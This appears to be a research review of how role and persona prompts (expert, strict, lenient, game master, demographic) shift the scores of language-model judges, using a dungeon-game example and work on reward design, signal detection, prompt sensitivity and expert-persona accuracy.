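# Effects of persona and role prompts on the judgments of language-model evaluators

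## Language-model judges and the roles they are given

A language-model judge is a language model that scores or rules on something, such as an answer to a question, a summary or the actions of another AI system. Researchers usually call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM is short for large language model). Its main appeal is lower cost, since human raters are slow and expensive. Older automatic measures, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count the words a text shares with a reference text, which is a poor guide to whether a story is good. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) lists grader, critic, verifier and examiner among the roles that models now fill under this name.

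Many judge prompts open by telling the model who it is: an expert evaluator, say, or a critical reviewer, or a game master. Such an opening is a role prompt, also called a persona. It takes seconds to write, and no standard exists for when to include one. Researchers typically choose a judge's prompt, rating scale and model by intuition, as Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) observe in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*

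Suppose an agent in a dungeon game can either sneak past a guard or kill the guard and take the key the guard carries. A judge has to score both moves from 1 to 10 for progress in the game. The killing may well be the stronger move, since the key will open something later, but outside the game it would be murder. A score of 4 for the killing would not show whether the judge was weighing its morality or its value in the game.

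### How a judge prompt is built

Gu and colleagues reduce the whole arrangement to one line:

$$\mathcal{E} \leftarrow \mathcal{P}_{LLM}(x \oplus C)$$

Here $x$ is the item under judgment, $C$ is the context around it (the prompt template and any earlier dialogue), $\oplus$ joins the two, $\mathcal{P}_{LLM}$ is the model's probability distribution over text, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the resulting evaluation. The model receives the role, the criteria and the agent's move as one stretch of text, with no separate channel for the rules, and its verdict is a continuation of that text. This is why a sentence about who the model is, or even a trivial rewording, could plausibly change a score.

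Roles usually go in a chat model's system message, a block of text that the developer places before anything the user writes and that sets the terms for what follows. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote a template that opens "Please act as an impartial judge". It then lists the factors to consider (helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, level of detail), calls for a short explanation, and fixes the exact format of the verdict so that a program can read it. The user's question and the answer to be graded follow between labelled markers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) uses this wording almost unchanged. For the dungeon, the system message would hold the role and the instruction to score progress from 1 to 10, and the item would describe the room, what the agent is carrying and the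 move it chose.

Written criteria, meaning explicit instructions on what to reward or penalise, vary a lot in detail. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, split a scoring prompt into a task description, the item, an optional reference answer and a rubric describing what earns each score from 1 to 5. Vaugrante and Hagendorff used judge prompts of three lengths. The shortest has a minimal instruction and, for ratings, the scale. The next adds fuller instructions and a few worked examples, and the longest also has scoring principles and a step-by-step procedure. A role on its own, such as "You are a game master", contains no such instructions, so the model has to work out what a game master would reward.

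A judge may score one item alone, compare two and pick the better, answer yes or no, or choose from a list. Zheng and colleagues point out that the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of systems, while single scores can miss small differences between two answers and tend to drift when the judge model changes. Pairwise judges may also favour whichever answer comes first, so the team runs each comparison in both orders and counts a win only if the same answer wins both times. In the guard example, a designer could ask a judge to score the two moves separately or to say which is better.

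### Checking the verdict

*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tests judges on problems with known answers. One model solves a problem, and a program extracts its final answer and compares it with the correct one. A second model, the judge, sees the question, the correct answer and the solution, and rules the solution "correct" or "incorrect". The judge's accuracy is the share of its rulings that match the program's.

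Other items have no answer to look up, so researchers usually compare the judge's scores with human ratings. For their rating tasks, Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten people rate the sentiment of each sentence and fifteen rate its toxicity, on a scale from 1 to 7, and treated the aggregate as the correct score. They report bias, which is the average of the judge's score minus the human score, and mean absolute error, which averages the size of the difference and ignores its sign. A judge that is one point too high on half the sentences and one point too low on the rest has a bias of zero and a mean absolute error of one. Li and colleagues use correlation, which measures whether the judge's scores rise and fall with the reference scores. Correlation would not reveal that a judge marks everything two points low. The choice of measure therefore determines whether researchers can detect a change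 in strictness (how high or low a judge scores across the board), a change in discernment (how well its scores separate better items from worse ones), or both.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis in which fewer than 8% of text-generation studies that used a language-model judge explicitly validated the judge against human judgment. The usual advice, which *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) repeats, is to compare the judge's judgments with human labels on a representative sample.

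That advice is harder to follow for the guard than it sounds, because no program can supply the correct score for a killing. The designer could play the game to the end many times and see which move wins more often, or could ask people to rate the moves. The choice of people would matter, since regular players of such games may well rate the killing differently from people who have never played one.

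### From score to reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more of it. Writing a formula for the reward by hand is difficult. It isn't clear, for instance, what formula would reward a negotiator for being "versatile".

*Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) proposed using a language model to produce the reward for training an agent. The prompt has four parts: a description of the task, the user's objective (a phrase or a few examples), a description of what the agent just did, and a question about whether that behaviour meets the objective. No part is reserved for a role, and the user's wishes are expressed through the objective. A program converts the text reply from GPT-3, the model used in the study, into a reward of 1 or 0. The agent updates on that reward and plays again,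 and another program describes the new outcome in words for the next prompt. The tasks were mostly games from economics, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or refuses. There was also a negotiation over books, hats and balls, in which a user might want a stubborn or competitive agent.

Later systems elaborate the same loop. *Grad2Reward* (2026) writes the common scheme as a formula,

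$$r(x, o \mid c, w) = w \cdot \mathbb{I}[z = \text{True}]$$

where $x$ is the query, $o$ the output under judgment, $c$ a written criterion, $w$ its weight and $z$ the judge's verdict on whether the output meets the criterion. The output earns $w$ if it does and nothing if it doesn't. The judge in *AgentEvolver* (2025) reads an agent's whole run of actions and checks whether the essential steps of a reference solution, or equivalents, appear in it. Language models can also write program code that computes the reward, a route that *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (2024) separates from giving the values directly. With code, the model is no longer judging anything at the moment the agent acts.

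*Large Language Models and Games*, a survey by Gallotta, Todd and colleagues (2024), describes two systems similar to the guard. MOTIF derives a reward for NetHack, a dungeon game, from a language model's preferences between game states. GALAD uses a language model to steer agents in text adventures towards morally acceptable actions. A judge that gives killing low scores would suit the designer of a system like GALAD, but it would be a problem for a designer who wanted it to judge only progress.

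How much trouble this causes depends on the gap between the two scores. The experiments in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) use GRPO, a training method that samples several responses to the same query (eight in that paper) and learns from their relative rewards. Suppose progress alone would earn 6 for sneaking and 8 for killing. If the judge takes two points off both, the scores become 4 and 6, and the agent still learns to kill. If it takes four points off only the killing because murder is wrong, the scores become 6 and 4, and the agent learns to sneak. Those four points are the judge's moral weight, which is how much it deducts because an act would be wrong in real life.

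### The kinds of role

Textbook prompts usually give the judge an occupation. The sample prompts in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) begin "You are an expert evaluator", both for scoring single responses and for comparing pairs. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* opens its example of a good prompt with the same words and compares it with a bad one that only asks which response is better. But the good prompt also includes four criteria, a required justification and a fixed output format, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the expert role. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that other evaluators have been given the role of a critic, a news author or a member of the general public.

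A second kind of role sets the judge's demeanour, such as harsh or supportive. Laddha and colleagues print the six role prompts they gave their judges. The "Strict" one describes "a highly critical academic reviewer", and the "Lenient" one "a supportive teacher grading student work". Both continue with several sentences of instructions, such as to penalise missing steps or to give partial credit, so these roles are largely sets of written criteria. The team places each role in a system message ahead of the ordinary judge prompt. The baseline is the same judge with no role and no system message.

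Demographic personas can also be used to reproduce the ratings of a particular group. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, put a profile of gender, age, race or education before the prompt and ask the judge to rate how offensive, polite or intimate a text is. They compare the judge's ratings with the spread of that group's own ratings, not with a single right answer. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), a systematic evaluation of demographic persona prompts, reviews 47 earlier papers and finds that they differ both in how the prompt tells the model to adopt a role and in how it presents the demographic details. Personas can also be narrower than a group. *Personalization of Large Language Models* (2024) reports a scheme that includes demographic personas, characters from life or fiction, and profiles built from one individual's data.

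In tabletop role-playing games, the game master creates the plot and characters, guides play and tells the players what comes of their actions. Gallotta and colleagues describe language models in this role, beginning with AI Dungeon, an online game in which a version of GPT-2 continued the story from whatever the player typed. Other models assist a human game master, for instance by generating random encounters. "Game master" is in a sense an occupation, but unlike "expert referee", it places the judge inside a fictional activity where killing a guard is an ordinary event.

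### Whose role it is

A prompt can assign a role to three parties, including the judge and the user (the person the model appears to be talking to), and studies often fail to distinguish them. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) separates the model's role from the user's in a study of factual questions, with prompts such as "You are a lawyer" for the model and "You are talking to a fireman" for the user. Tseng and colleagues apply the same distinction to the whole persona literature, using "role-playing" when the persona belongs to the model and "personalization" when it belongs to the user.

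When a judge evaluates role-play, the persona in its prompt may describe the character being judged rather than the judge. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026) gives a judge a speaker's personality profile and has it rate how well a reply fits that profile, from 1 to 5. *Emotion-Aware and Context-Grounded Dialogue Agents for Personalized Video Game Interactions* (2026) uses a similar setup for a video game companion, giving the judge the player's words, the state of the game, a description of the companion and the companion's reply.

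In the dungeon example, the judge, the user and the character can each have a different role. The judge could be a game master, and the user could be a child or a game developer testing a level. The character could be a hired assassin. Killing the guard would then be in character, and even a judge with no role might score it higher for that reason. If an experiment changes the character's role and the scores change, it has not tested the effect of the judge's role.

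### Why "game master" looks like a solution

An obvious first idea for a designer who wants to score only an agent's progress is to tell the judge that it is a game master. If a judge takes points off because the agent killed a guard, a likely reason is that human feedback in training brought language models closer to human values. Gu and colleagues credit that alignment with making the models usable as judges. But models have presumably also been trained on a great deal of writing about fantasy games, in which players routinely kill guards and the game master describes the result and moves on. Tseng and colleagues describe role-playing as a way to elicit what a model already knows about a role. If the game-master role elicited that material, the judge would treat the guard's death as a change in the state of the game, in which the agent now has the key and someone may have heard the noise.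 The same short instruction would cover theft, poisoning and arson, so the designer would not have to foresee each act and write a rule for it.

The sentence is weak because it mentions neither killing nor scoring. Gallotta and colleagues describe a game master whose job is to prepare stories, guide play and settle what happens, not to mark each move out of ten. The designer is relying on the model to infer from a job title that a murder should not lower the score. A written criterion could state this directly by telling the model to score only progress and ignore whether the act would be wrong in real life.

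## What a role could change in a judge's scores

A game-master role could raise the score for killing the guard in more than one way. It might make the judge more generous about every move, or it might make the judge care less that killing is wrong. A designer who looked only at the killing couldn't tell the two apart, yet they would have very different effects on the agent. A small formula helps to separate them. It is an illustration devised for the guard example, not a finding from the literature:

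$$\text{score} = a + b \times \text{quality} - m \times \text{harm} + \text{noise}$$

Quality is how well a move serves the task, and harm is how bad the act would be in real life. Both range from 0 to 10. The constant $a$ stands for strictness (a higher $a$ means a more lenient judge), $b$ for discernment, and $m$ for moral weight, the number of points deducted per unit of harm. A role may change any of the three.

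Let sneaking have quality 6 and harm 0, and killing quality 8 and harm 8. With $b = 1$ throughout and the noise left out, the scores on a scale from 0 to 10 are:

| Judge | $a$ | $m$ | Sneaking | Killing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 0.5 | 7 | 5 |
| Lenient role | 2 | 0.5 | 8 | 6 |
| Role that lowers moral weight | 1 | 0.1 | 7 | 8.2 |

The lenient role raises both moves' scores by a point, so sneaking stays ahead. Only the third judge prefers the killing. The order flips when $m$ drops below 0.25, so a role can change the moral weight without changing which move scores higher. At $m = 0.3$, for example, the killing rises from 5 to 6.6, but sneaking still scores higher, at 7.

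An experiment that scores only killings can't distinguish these cases. A rise from 5 to 8.2 could mean that $m$ fell to 0.1 or that the judge became 3.2 points more lenient about everything. The experimenter also needs to score a harmless move of the same quality, such as finding a spare key under a mat. The baseline judge would give that move 9, and the four-point gap between it and the killing is the moral deduction. If a role narrows the gap, it has lowered the moral weight, but if both scores rise equally, it has only made the judge more lenient.

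Published models of judges' scores have a similar shape. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a score as the true reward plus a bias term plus noise, where the bias covers tendencies such as favouring long answers. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, borrow a model from educational testing that separates how good a piece of work is from how harsh its marker was:

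$$\log \frac{P(\text{score} = c+1)}{P(\text{score} = c)} = \theta_i - \rho_r - \delta_d - \tau_c$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the quality of item $i$, $\rho_r$ is the severity of rater $r$, $\delta_d$ is the difficulty of scoring well on dimension $d$ (such as coherence), and $\tau_c$ is the difficulty of moving from score $c$ to the next higher score. The model gives quality the same weight for every rater, so it has no counterpart to $b$ and could not show that a role had made a judge's scores more sensitive to quality.

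The guard formula is too simple to describe a judge that treats killing as absolutely forbidden. Such a judge would give killing the lowest score however useful it is, and no single value of $m$ would fit its scores.

### Pass or fail

Many judges only pass or fail an item. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, does for such verdicts what the formula does for scores. It assumes that the judge forms some impression of how good each item is and passes the item if the impression exceeds a threshold. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, who apply the theory to models deciding whether to take an action, give the standard formulas:

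$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(z(H) + z(FA)\big)$$

Here $H$ is the share of good items that the judge passes, $FA$ is the share of bad items it passes, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. The sensitivity $d'$ measures how far apart good and bad items lie in the judge's impression, so it corresponds to discernment. The criterion $c$ gives the position of the threshold, and is positive for a strict judge and negative for a lenient one.

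Take a judge with $d' = 2$ and move nothing but the threshold:

| Threshold | Good items passed | Bad items passed | Accuracy with 80 good, 20 bad | Accuracy with 20 good, 80 bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral ($c = 0$) | 84% | 16% | 84% | 84% |
| Lenient ($c = -0.5$) | 93% | 31% | 88% | 74% |
| Strict ($c = 0.5$) | 69% | 7% | 74% | 88% |

A lenient role would appear to improve the judge on the first set of items and make it much worse on the second, although the judge tells good items from bad equally well in every row. A claim that a role made a judge "more accurate" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of the test items were good. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of a vision-language model that assesses building damage, warns of the same problem in test sets with many severe cases. It reports a pure threshold shift only when $c$ changes by more than 0.10 and $d'$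 changes by 0.10 or less.

Dong and colleagues deliberately shifted models' thresholds by altering their internal activations, then trained each model to imitate its own shifted copy. Sensitivity did not change significantly. Accuracy rose when a model had initially been too reluctant to act and fell when it had been too ready to act.

Judges with similar accuracy can also have very different thresholds. *Judging the Judges* (2024) was an early attempt to separate the two. It used a cruder model, in which a judge rules correctly with probability $P_c$ and otherwise passes the item with probability $P_+$. Three of its judges had almost the same $P_c$, between 0.66 and 0.70, but their $P_+$ values were 0.19, 0.87 and 0.99.

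Prompt wording can shift the balance of errors in current models too. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten models judge 600 answers to very hard questions, with the correct answer supplied. The level of detail in the prompt changed accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points on average, but wrongly passed answers fell from 81.3% of errors under the shortest prompt to 52.4% under the longest. Nine of the ten models showed this shift towards strictness. It amounted to only about six errors per judge, because the judges averaged 96.5% accuracy, or roughly 21 errors each.

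A threshold also distorts comparisons between the systems being tested. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. If half of a system's answers are correct, this judge passes 60% of all its answers. If 90% are correct, it passes 84%. The judge overrates systems that are less than 75% correct and underrates those that are more than 75% correct. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) shows that such a judge shrinks every true difference by the factor $H - FA$, known as Youden's $J$. Here $J$ is 0.6, so two systems that are ten points apart appear six points apart.

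An intervention may change both sensitivity and the threshold. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, affects only the threshold. Across 168,000 trials with three models, it changed sensitivity as well. There is no reason to expect a role to affect only one of the two.

A judge that gives weight to morality may rank moves in a different order, which is easily mistaken for a change in its threshold. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) explains the difference in a study of models judging whether a person or an AI wrote a text. A bias towards one answer shifts the threshold for all texts alike, so it cannot make a model rank the texts in the wrong order. If the order is reversed, the model is reading the evidence backwards. In the guard example, the baseline judge scores sneaking 7 and the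 killing 5, although the killing is the stronger move. If the pass mark is 6, the sneaking passes and the killing fails. No pass mark would reverse those results, and a designer who responds by asking for a more lenient judge will get one that passes both.

### When a uniform shift reaches the agent

If a role makes a judge score everything one point higher, the effect on a learning agent depends on how the training method uses the scores. Pairwise comparisons are unaffected, because both moves gain a point and the same one still wins.

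The shift also cancels in GRPO, since only the relative rewards within a group of responses count. *RecurSE* (2026), which uses this kind of training for judges themselves, gives the calculation:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The advantage $\hat{A}_i$ pushes the agent towards or away from response $i$. $R_i$ is the reward for that response, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. In a group of two moves, the baseline scores of 7 and 5 become advantages of +1 for sneaking and −1 for killing. The lenient scores of 8 and 6 give the same advantages. With $m = 0.1$ the signs swap. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves a general lemma that adding a constant to every reward in a group leaves the advantages unchanged.

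The drawback of dividing by $\sigma$ is that the results in a group of two are always +1 and −1, however narrow the gap between the scores. A judge with $m = 0.24$ would score the killing 7.08 and sneaking 7, and that 0.08-point gap would push the agent towards killing as strongly as a three-point gap. Noise could easily reverse such a small gap. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) finds that noise spoils group-normalised training when it is large compared with the true differences within the group.

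The cancellation also assumes that the scale doesn't cut off any scores. Suppose a role lowers $m$ to 0.1 and makes the judge so lenient that $a = 4$. The formula gives sneaking 10 and killing 11.2, but the scale stops at 10, so both moves get 10 and the preference disappears. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the advantage is then zero divided by zero. *RecurSE* adds a millionth to $\sigma$ to avoid this, so the advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. Scores have also crowded near the top of the scale in practice. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), judges gave reference answers average scores above 4.5 on some tasks, which left little room for different prompts to change the results.

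With a fixed pass mark, a uniform shift in the judge's scores can change which actions the agent is rewarded for. If every score of 6 or more earns a reward of 1, the baseline judge rewards sneaking but not killing, while the lenient judge rewards both. The agent then has no reason to avoid killing, even though the lenient judge still ranks it below sneaking. Reward designs that turn a yes or no from the judge into 1 or 0 have this weakness.

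The shift also matters when the judge scores every step and the agent can affect how long the game lasts. Suppose one route through the dungeon takes four moves that score 5 each, a total of 20, and a slow route takes nine moves that score 2 each, a total of 18. If the judge becomes one point more lenient, the totals become 24 and 27. The agent now does better by taking the slow route, although the judge still ranks the moves the same way. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem in inferring rewards from people's choices between pieces of behaviour. The pieces are equally long, so adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't affect the choices, but it can change which behaviour is best when whole episodes differ in length. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*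 (2023) notes that researchers commonly force all episodes to the same length, which removes the problem. A designer could also have the judge score the whole run once, at the end.

### Telling a role from prompt noise

All of this assumes that the experimenter knows what the role did to the scores. But adding a role also changes the prompt's wording, and wording alone moves scores. When *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) removed the list of valid scores from a prompt without changing its meaning, about 30% of the scores moved by one point. Li and colleagues shuffled the order of the five score descriptions in a rubric. On one benchmark, GPT-4o's correlation with human scores rose from 0.57 to 0.60, while the correlation for Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, fell from 0.51 to 0.49. If adding a role raised a judge's correlation by 0.03, the gain would be no larger than the one GPT-4o showed after the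 shuffle.

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how much verdicts change with prompt wording. They tested five judge models on five wordings of each prompt, which human reviewers had checked for equivalence. They used a version of kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when verdicts always match and 0 when they match no more often than chance. Running an identical prompt five times gave 0.89, while the different wordings averaged 0.40. However, identical prompts at a temperature of 0.7 reached only 0.39, so random sampling can lower agreement as much as rewording does. The team lists role framing as one kind of surface variation in its paraphrases, so some of what it counts as noise may be the effect that a study of roles is trying to measure.

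Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) separate these sources most cleanly in *JudgeSense*. They gave 25 judges an instruction twice and a reworded version twice, then measured how much less often each judge agreed with itself across wordings than on the same wording. Claude Haiku repeated its coherence rating 99.8% of the time on the same prompt and 79.2% of the time on a reworded one, a drop of 20.6 points. The average drop was 18.1 points for rating coherence from 1 to 5, and between 3.4 and 5.7 points on three tasks with only two possible answers. Most of the coherence disagreements were by a single point, and merging the five scores into "high" and "low" removed nearly three fifths of the drop on that task.

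A noisy judge can look stable on this measure. One version of DeepSeek lost only 0.2 points on coherence, but it gave the same rating to the same prompt just 63% of the time, so its consistency had little room to fall. Bellibatlu and colleagues do not interpret results from any judge whose repeated ratings agree less than 90% of the time, and an experiment on roles could sensibly use the same cutoff.

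Averages are steadier than individual scores. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges on AI agents' use of software tools, found that one judge's overall alignment varied by at most 0.6 percentage points across three temperatures, while small wording changes shifted alignment by 1 to 5 points. This need not conflict with the low kappa reported by Subasic and colleagues. Individual verdicts can flip in both directions and leave the total unchanged, but the flips still matter for an agent that learns from each verdict.

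A convincing test of a role therefore needs several comparisons. The experimenter should first run the baseline many times, because a sampled model can give a different score on each run. Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, averaged 20 responses for every score. Averaging reduces the randomness of sampling but not the effect of the particular wording, so the experimenter also needs several paraphrases of the role and of the baseline prompt. Suppose five baseline wordings score the killing between 4.4 and 5.6, and five wordings of the game-master role score it between 5.0 and 6.2. The averages might differ by 0.6, but two baseline wordings can differ by 1.2, so wording alone could explain the difference. If the game-master wordings all produced scores between 7.8 and 8.6, wording would be a poor explanation.

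Paraphrases of a role prompt have to be modest enough to leave the role unchanged. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses typos, line breaks and synonyms to test a judge's stability, and argues that a restructured prompt is effectively a new measuring instrument. Replacing "You are a game master" with "You run a tabletop game" seems safe, but adding "and you enjoy a bloody story" would change the role.

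Irrelevant roles can help show whether a score changes because of what the role says or simply because the prompt assigns a role. Any opening sentence about identity makes the prompt longer and may make the model behave more formally or more playfully. If "You are an expert gardener" raises the killing's score as much as "You are a game master" does, then knowledge of games doesn't explain the increase. The same check would be useful for strict and lenient roles, and for personas that rate wrongdoing as members of a profession.

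Refusals should be counted separately from garbled replies, as Bellibatlu and colleagues do. Claude Sonnet refused about a quarter of the prompts in their relevance task, which drew on research about COVID-19. Refusals pose a greater risk when the judge scores killings, because a role might change which moves the judge scores at all. Suppose seven of ten killings deserve a 5 and three especially cruel ones deserve a 2. A baseline judge that refuses to score the three cruel ones has an average of 5, while a judge given the game master role that scores all ten has an average of 4.1. The role would seem to have made the judge harsher, although it only stopped the refusals.

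### Shares of variance and points

Studies with many judges and prompts often report their results as $\eta^2$ (eta squared), the share of all the variation in the scores that goes with one factor:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{factor}}}{SS_{\text{total}}}$$

$SS$ stands for sum of squares. The numerator adds up the squared distance between each role's average and the overall average, counted once per score. The denominator adds up the squared distance between each individual score and the overall average. An $\eta^2$ of 0.5 for the role means that half of the variation in scores is associated with the role, but it does not show how many points the scores vary by.

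The share of the variance in scores that a role explains, $\eta^2$, depends heavily on what else varies in the experiment, and an experimenter can shrink it just by adding more varied items. Suppose a judge scores one killing hundreds of times, half with a role and half without. The two averages differ by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and the scores within each half have a standard deviation of 0.1. Then $\eta^2$ is 0.5, which sounds enormous for such a small shift. In another experiment, the role moves the average by two points, but the items vary widely in quality and the standard deviation within each half is 3. There $\eta^2$ is only 0.1, although the shift is ten times larger.

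In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, the choice of judge model accounted for 0.087 of the variance across tasks (0.438 on summarization alone) and the prompting strategy for 0.012. The interaction between judge and strategy accounted for 0.056, more than four times the strategy's own share. An interaction means that the same prompt affects different judges differently. If a role added a point with one model and removed a point with another, its average effect would be zero, which would mislead a designer who uses only the first model. One judge, Gemma 27B, seems to contribute a good deal to the interaction, since it scored unusually low under the plainest prompt but close to the other judges under the rest.

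Statistical significance has a similar weakness, because with enough items almost any difference is significant. Of the 240 judge designs that Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested on ratings of sentiment and toxicity, 67% differed significantly from the human ratings, but the average deviation was 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 7. In the guard example, the baseline judge scores sneaking two points above killing, so a role changes the preferred move only if it raises killing by more than two points relative to sneaking.

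## Expert roles and accuracy

Expert roles should be easiest to test on questions with known answers. For example, researchers can check whether telling a model "You are an expert chemist" raises its score on a chemistry exam. They have run many experiments of this kind since 2023. In the better-controlled studies, the role adds little or no accuracy, although it often changes how the answers read.

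### Why a role might help

A language model learns from text of very uneven quality. After a question about chest pain, that text may contain a cardiologist's answer or a stranger's guess on a forum. The model produces a plausible continuation of its prompt, so mentioning a cardiologist should make a cardiologist's kind of answer more likely. On this view, the model already has the knowledge, and the role only helps to retrieve it.

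*Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021), an early paper on prompting GPT-3, argued that a character's name can stand in for a long set of instructions. A user with a moral question could ask for Gandhi's answer or Ayn Rand's instead of writing out criteria. *Guided scenarios with simulated expert personae* (2023) applied similar reasoning to specialists, arguing that a model learns patterns of behaviour as well as facts from its training text. The companies that sell the models also recommended expert roles. *Playing Pretend*, a 2025 Wharton business school report by Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, cites OpenAI's suggested prompt "You are a world-class Python developer" and comparable recommendations from Google and Anthropic.

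The argument for expert roles holds only if a model with no role gives something worse than its best answer. That was plausible for GPT-3, which just continued text. Later chat models have been trained extensively to answer questions well, so they may already give the expert's answer without a role.

### Early reports of gains

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *ExpertPrompting*, had GPT-3.5 write a detailed expert identity for each of 52,000 instructions and then answer the instruction in that identity. GPT-4 compared 500 of these answers with ordinary ones and preferred the expert answer 48.5% of the time and the ordinary answer 23%. But the expert answers were longer, averaging 138 words against 108, and GPT-4 may have favoured length. The identities also included more than a profession. The one for "Describe the structure of an atom" was a paragraph about a physicist that mentioned protons,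 neutrons, electron shells and nuclear forces, which is close to an outline of the answer.

*A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) tested the technique on reasoning benchmarks and found an average accuracy gain of 1%, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). The replication counted correct answers, whereas Xu and colleagues counted a grader's preferences, so both results could be correct.

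The gains in two other early papers may also not come from expertise. *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (2023) found that a model impersonating an expert in the right field did better than one impersonating an expert in the wrong field. In a review of 21 such papers in *Principled Personas* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues point out that this study had no condition without a persona. The gap could therefore mean that the wrong expert persona hurts performance. *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (2023) reported that role-play beat both a plain prompt and "Let's think step by step" on most of twelve benchmarks. Its explanation was that the role leads the model to reason in steps. If that is right, any other prompt that made the model write out its reasoning might work as well.

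### A test of 162 roles

The largest early test used factual questions and separated the model's role from the user's. The study exists in two versions with opposite conclusions. In the 2023 version, *Is "A Helpful Assistant" the Best Role for Large Language Models?*, Zheng, Pei and Jurgens tested three models, each with at most 11 billion parameters, on 2,457 questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. They tried 162 roles, of which 112 were occupations and the rest were relationships such as friend or mother. Adding a role raised accuracy by at least 20% over a control prompt that contained only the question. Expertise is unlikely to explain the gain, because roles such as friend and coworker generally led to higher accuracy than professions did.

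The gain disappeared in the revised version of October 2024, retitled *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*. This time the team tested nine models from four families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, on 2,410 questions. Most roles had no significant effect on accuracy, and some lowered it. Accuracy was 0.4 percentage points higher with a role from the question's own field, such as a lawyer for a law question, than with a role from another field.

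Zheng and colleagues also tested whether a program could choose the best role for each question. Accuracy rose substantially when they picked, in hindsight, a role that had produced the right answer. But this upper bound overstates the benefit of choosing roles well. If 162 prompts each led to an independent guess among four options, at least one guess would almost certainly be right, even if the roles had no effect.

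Most methods for choosing a role in advance were barely better than choosing one at random, and for Qwen they were worse. One method chose the role most similar to the question. Another predicted the question's field, correctly 78% of the time, and used that field's best-performing role. A third used a classifier trained to predict the best role directly.

### Matched experts, wrong experts and favourite colours

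Basil and colleagues used harder questions and newer models. Their first benchmark, GPQA Diamond, has 198 PhD-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which people with doctorates in the relevant field score 65%. Their second was 300 MMLU-Pro questions in engineering, law and chemistry, each with ten options. Six models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash) answered every question 25 times under each prompt. The personas ranged from "a world-class expert" in one of eight fields to a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese.

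On GPQA, no expert persona reliably beat the baseline for any model. The only significant gain, 9.8 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, came from the persona of a young child who sometimes mixes things up. The team treats it as a quirk of that model. On MMLU-Pro, no expert persona significantly improved accuracy for five of the six models, and there were nine significant losses. The sixth, Gemini 2.0 Flash, made modest gains with five expert personas, including 8.9 points with the engineer.

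Personas with little knowledge often lowered accuracy. All three reduced o4-mini's accuracy on GPQA. So a role can apparently make a model play a character who knows less than the model does, but it can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

The team also compared matched and mismatched expert personas, for example by giving a physics question to a physics, maths or economics expert. The matched expert did not significantly beat the baseline on GPQA. When given an unrelated expert persona, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer in an average of 10.56 of every 25 trials, usually citing a lack of expertise.

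The baseline in this study still gave the model a minimal role, because the team kept GPQA's usual system prompt, "You are a very intelligent assistant, who follows instructions directly." The GPQA result therefore shows only that "world-class expert" did not improve accuracy over "very intelligent assistant".

Luz de Araujo and colleagues covered more ground, with nine open models of between 2 and 72 billion parameters and 27 tasks in factual knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. They define the advantage of a persona $p$ on a task $T$ as

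$$\text{Adv}(p, T) = M(p, T) - M(\varnothing, T)$$

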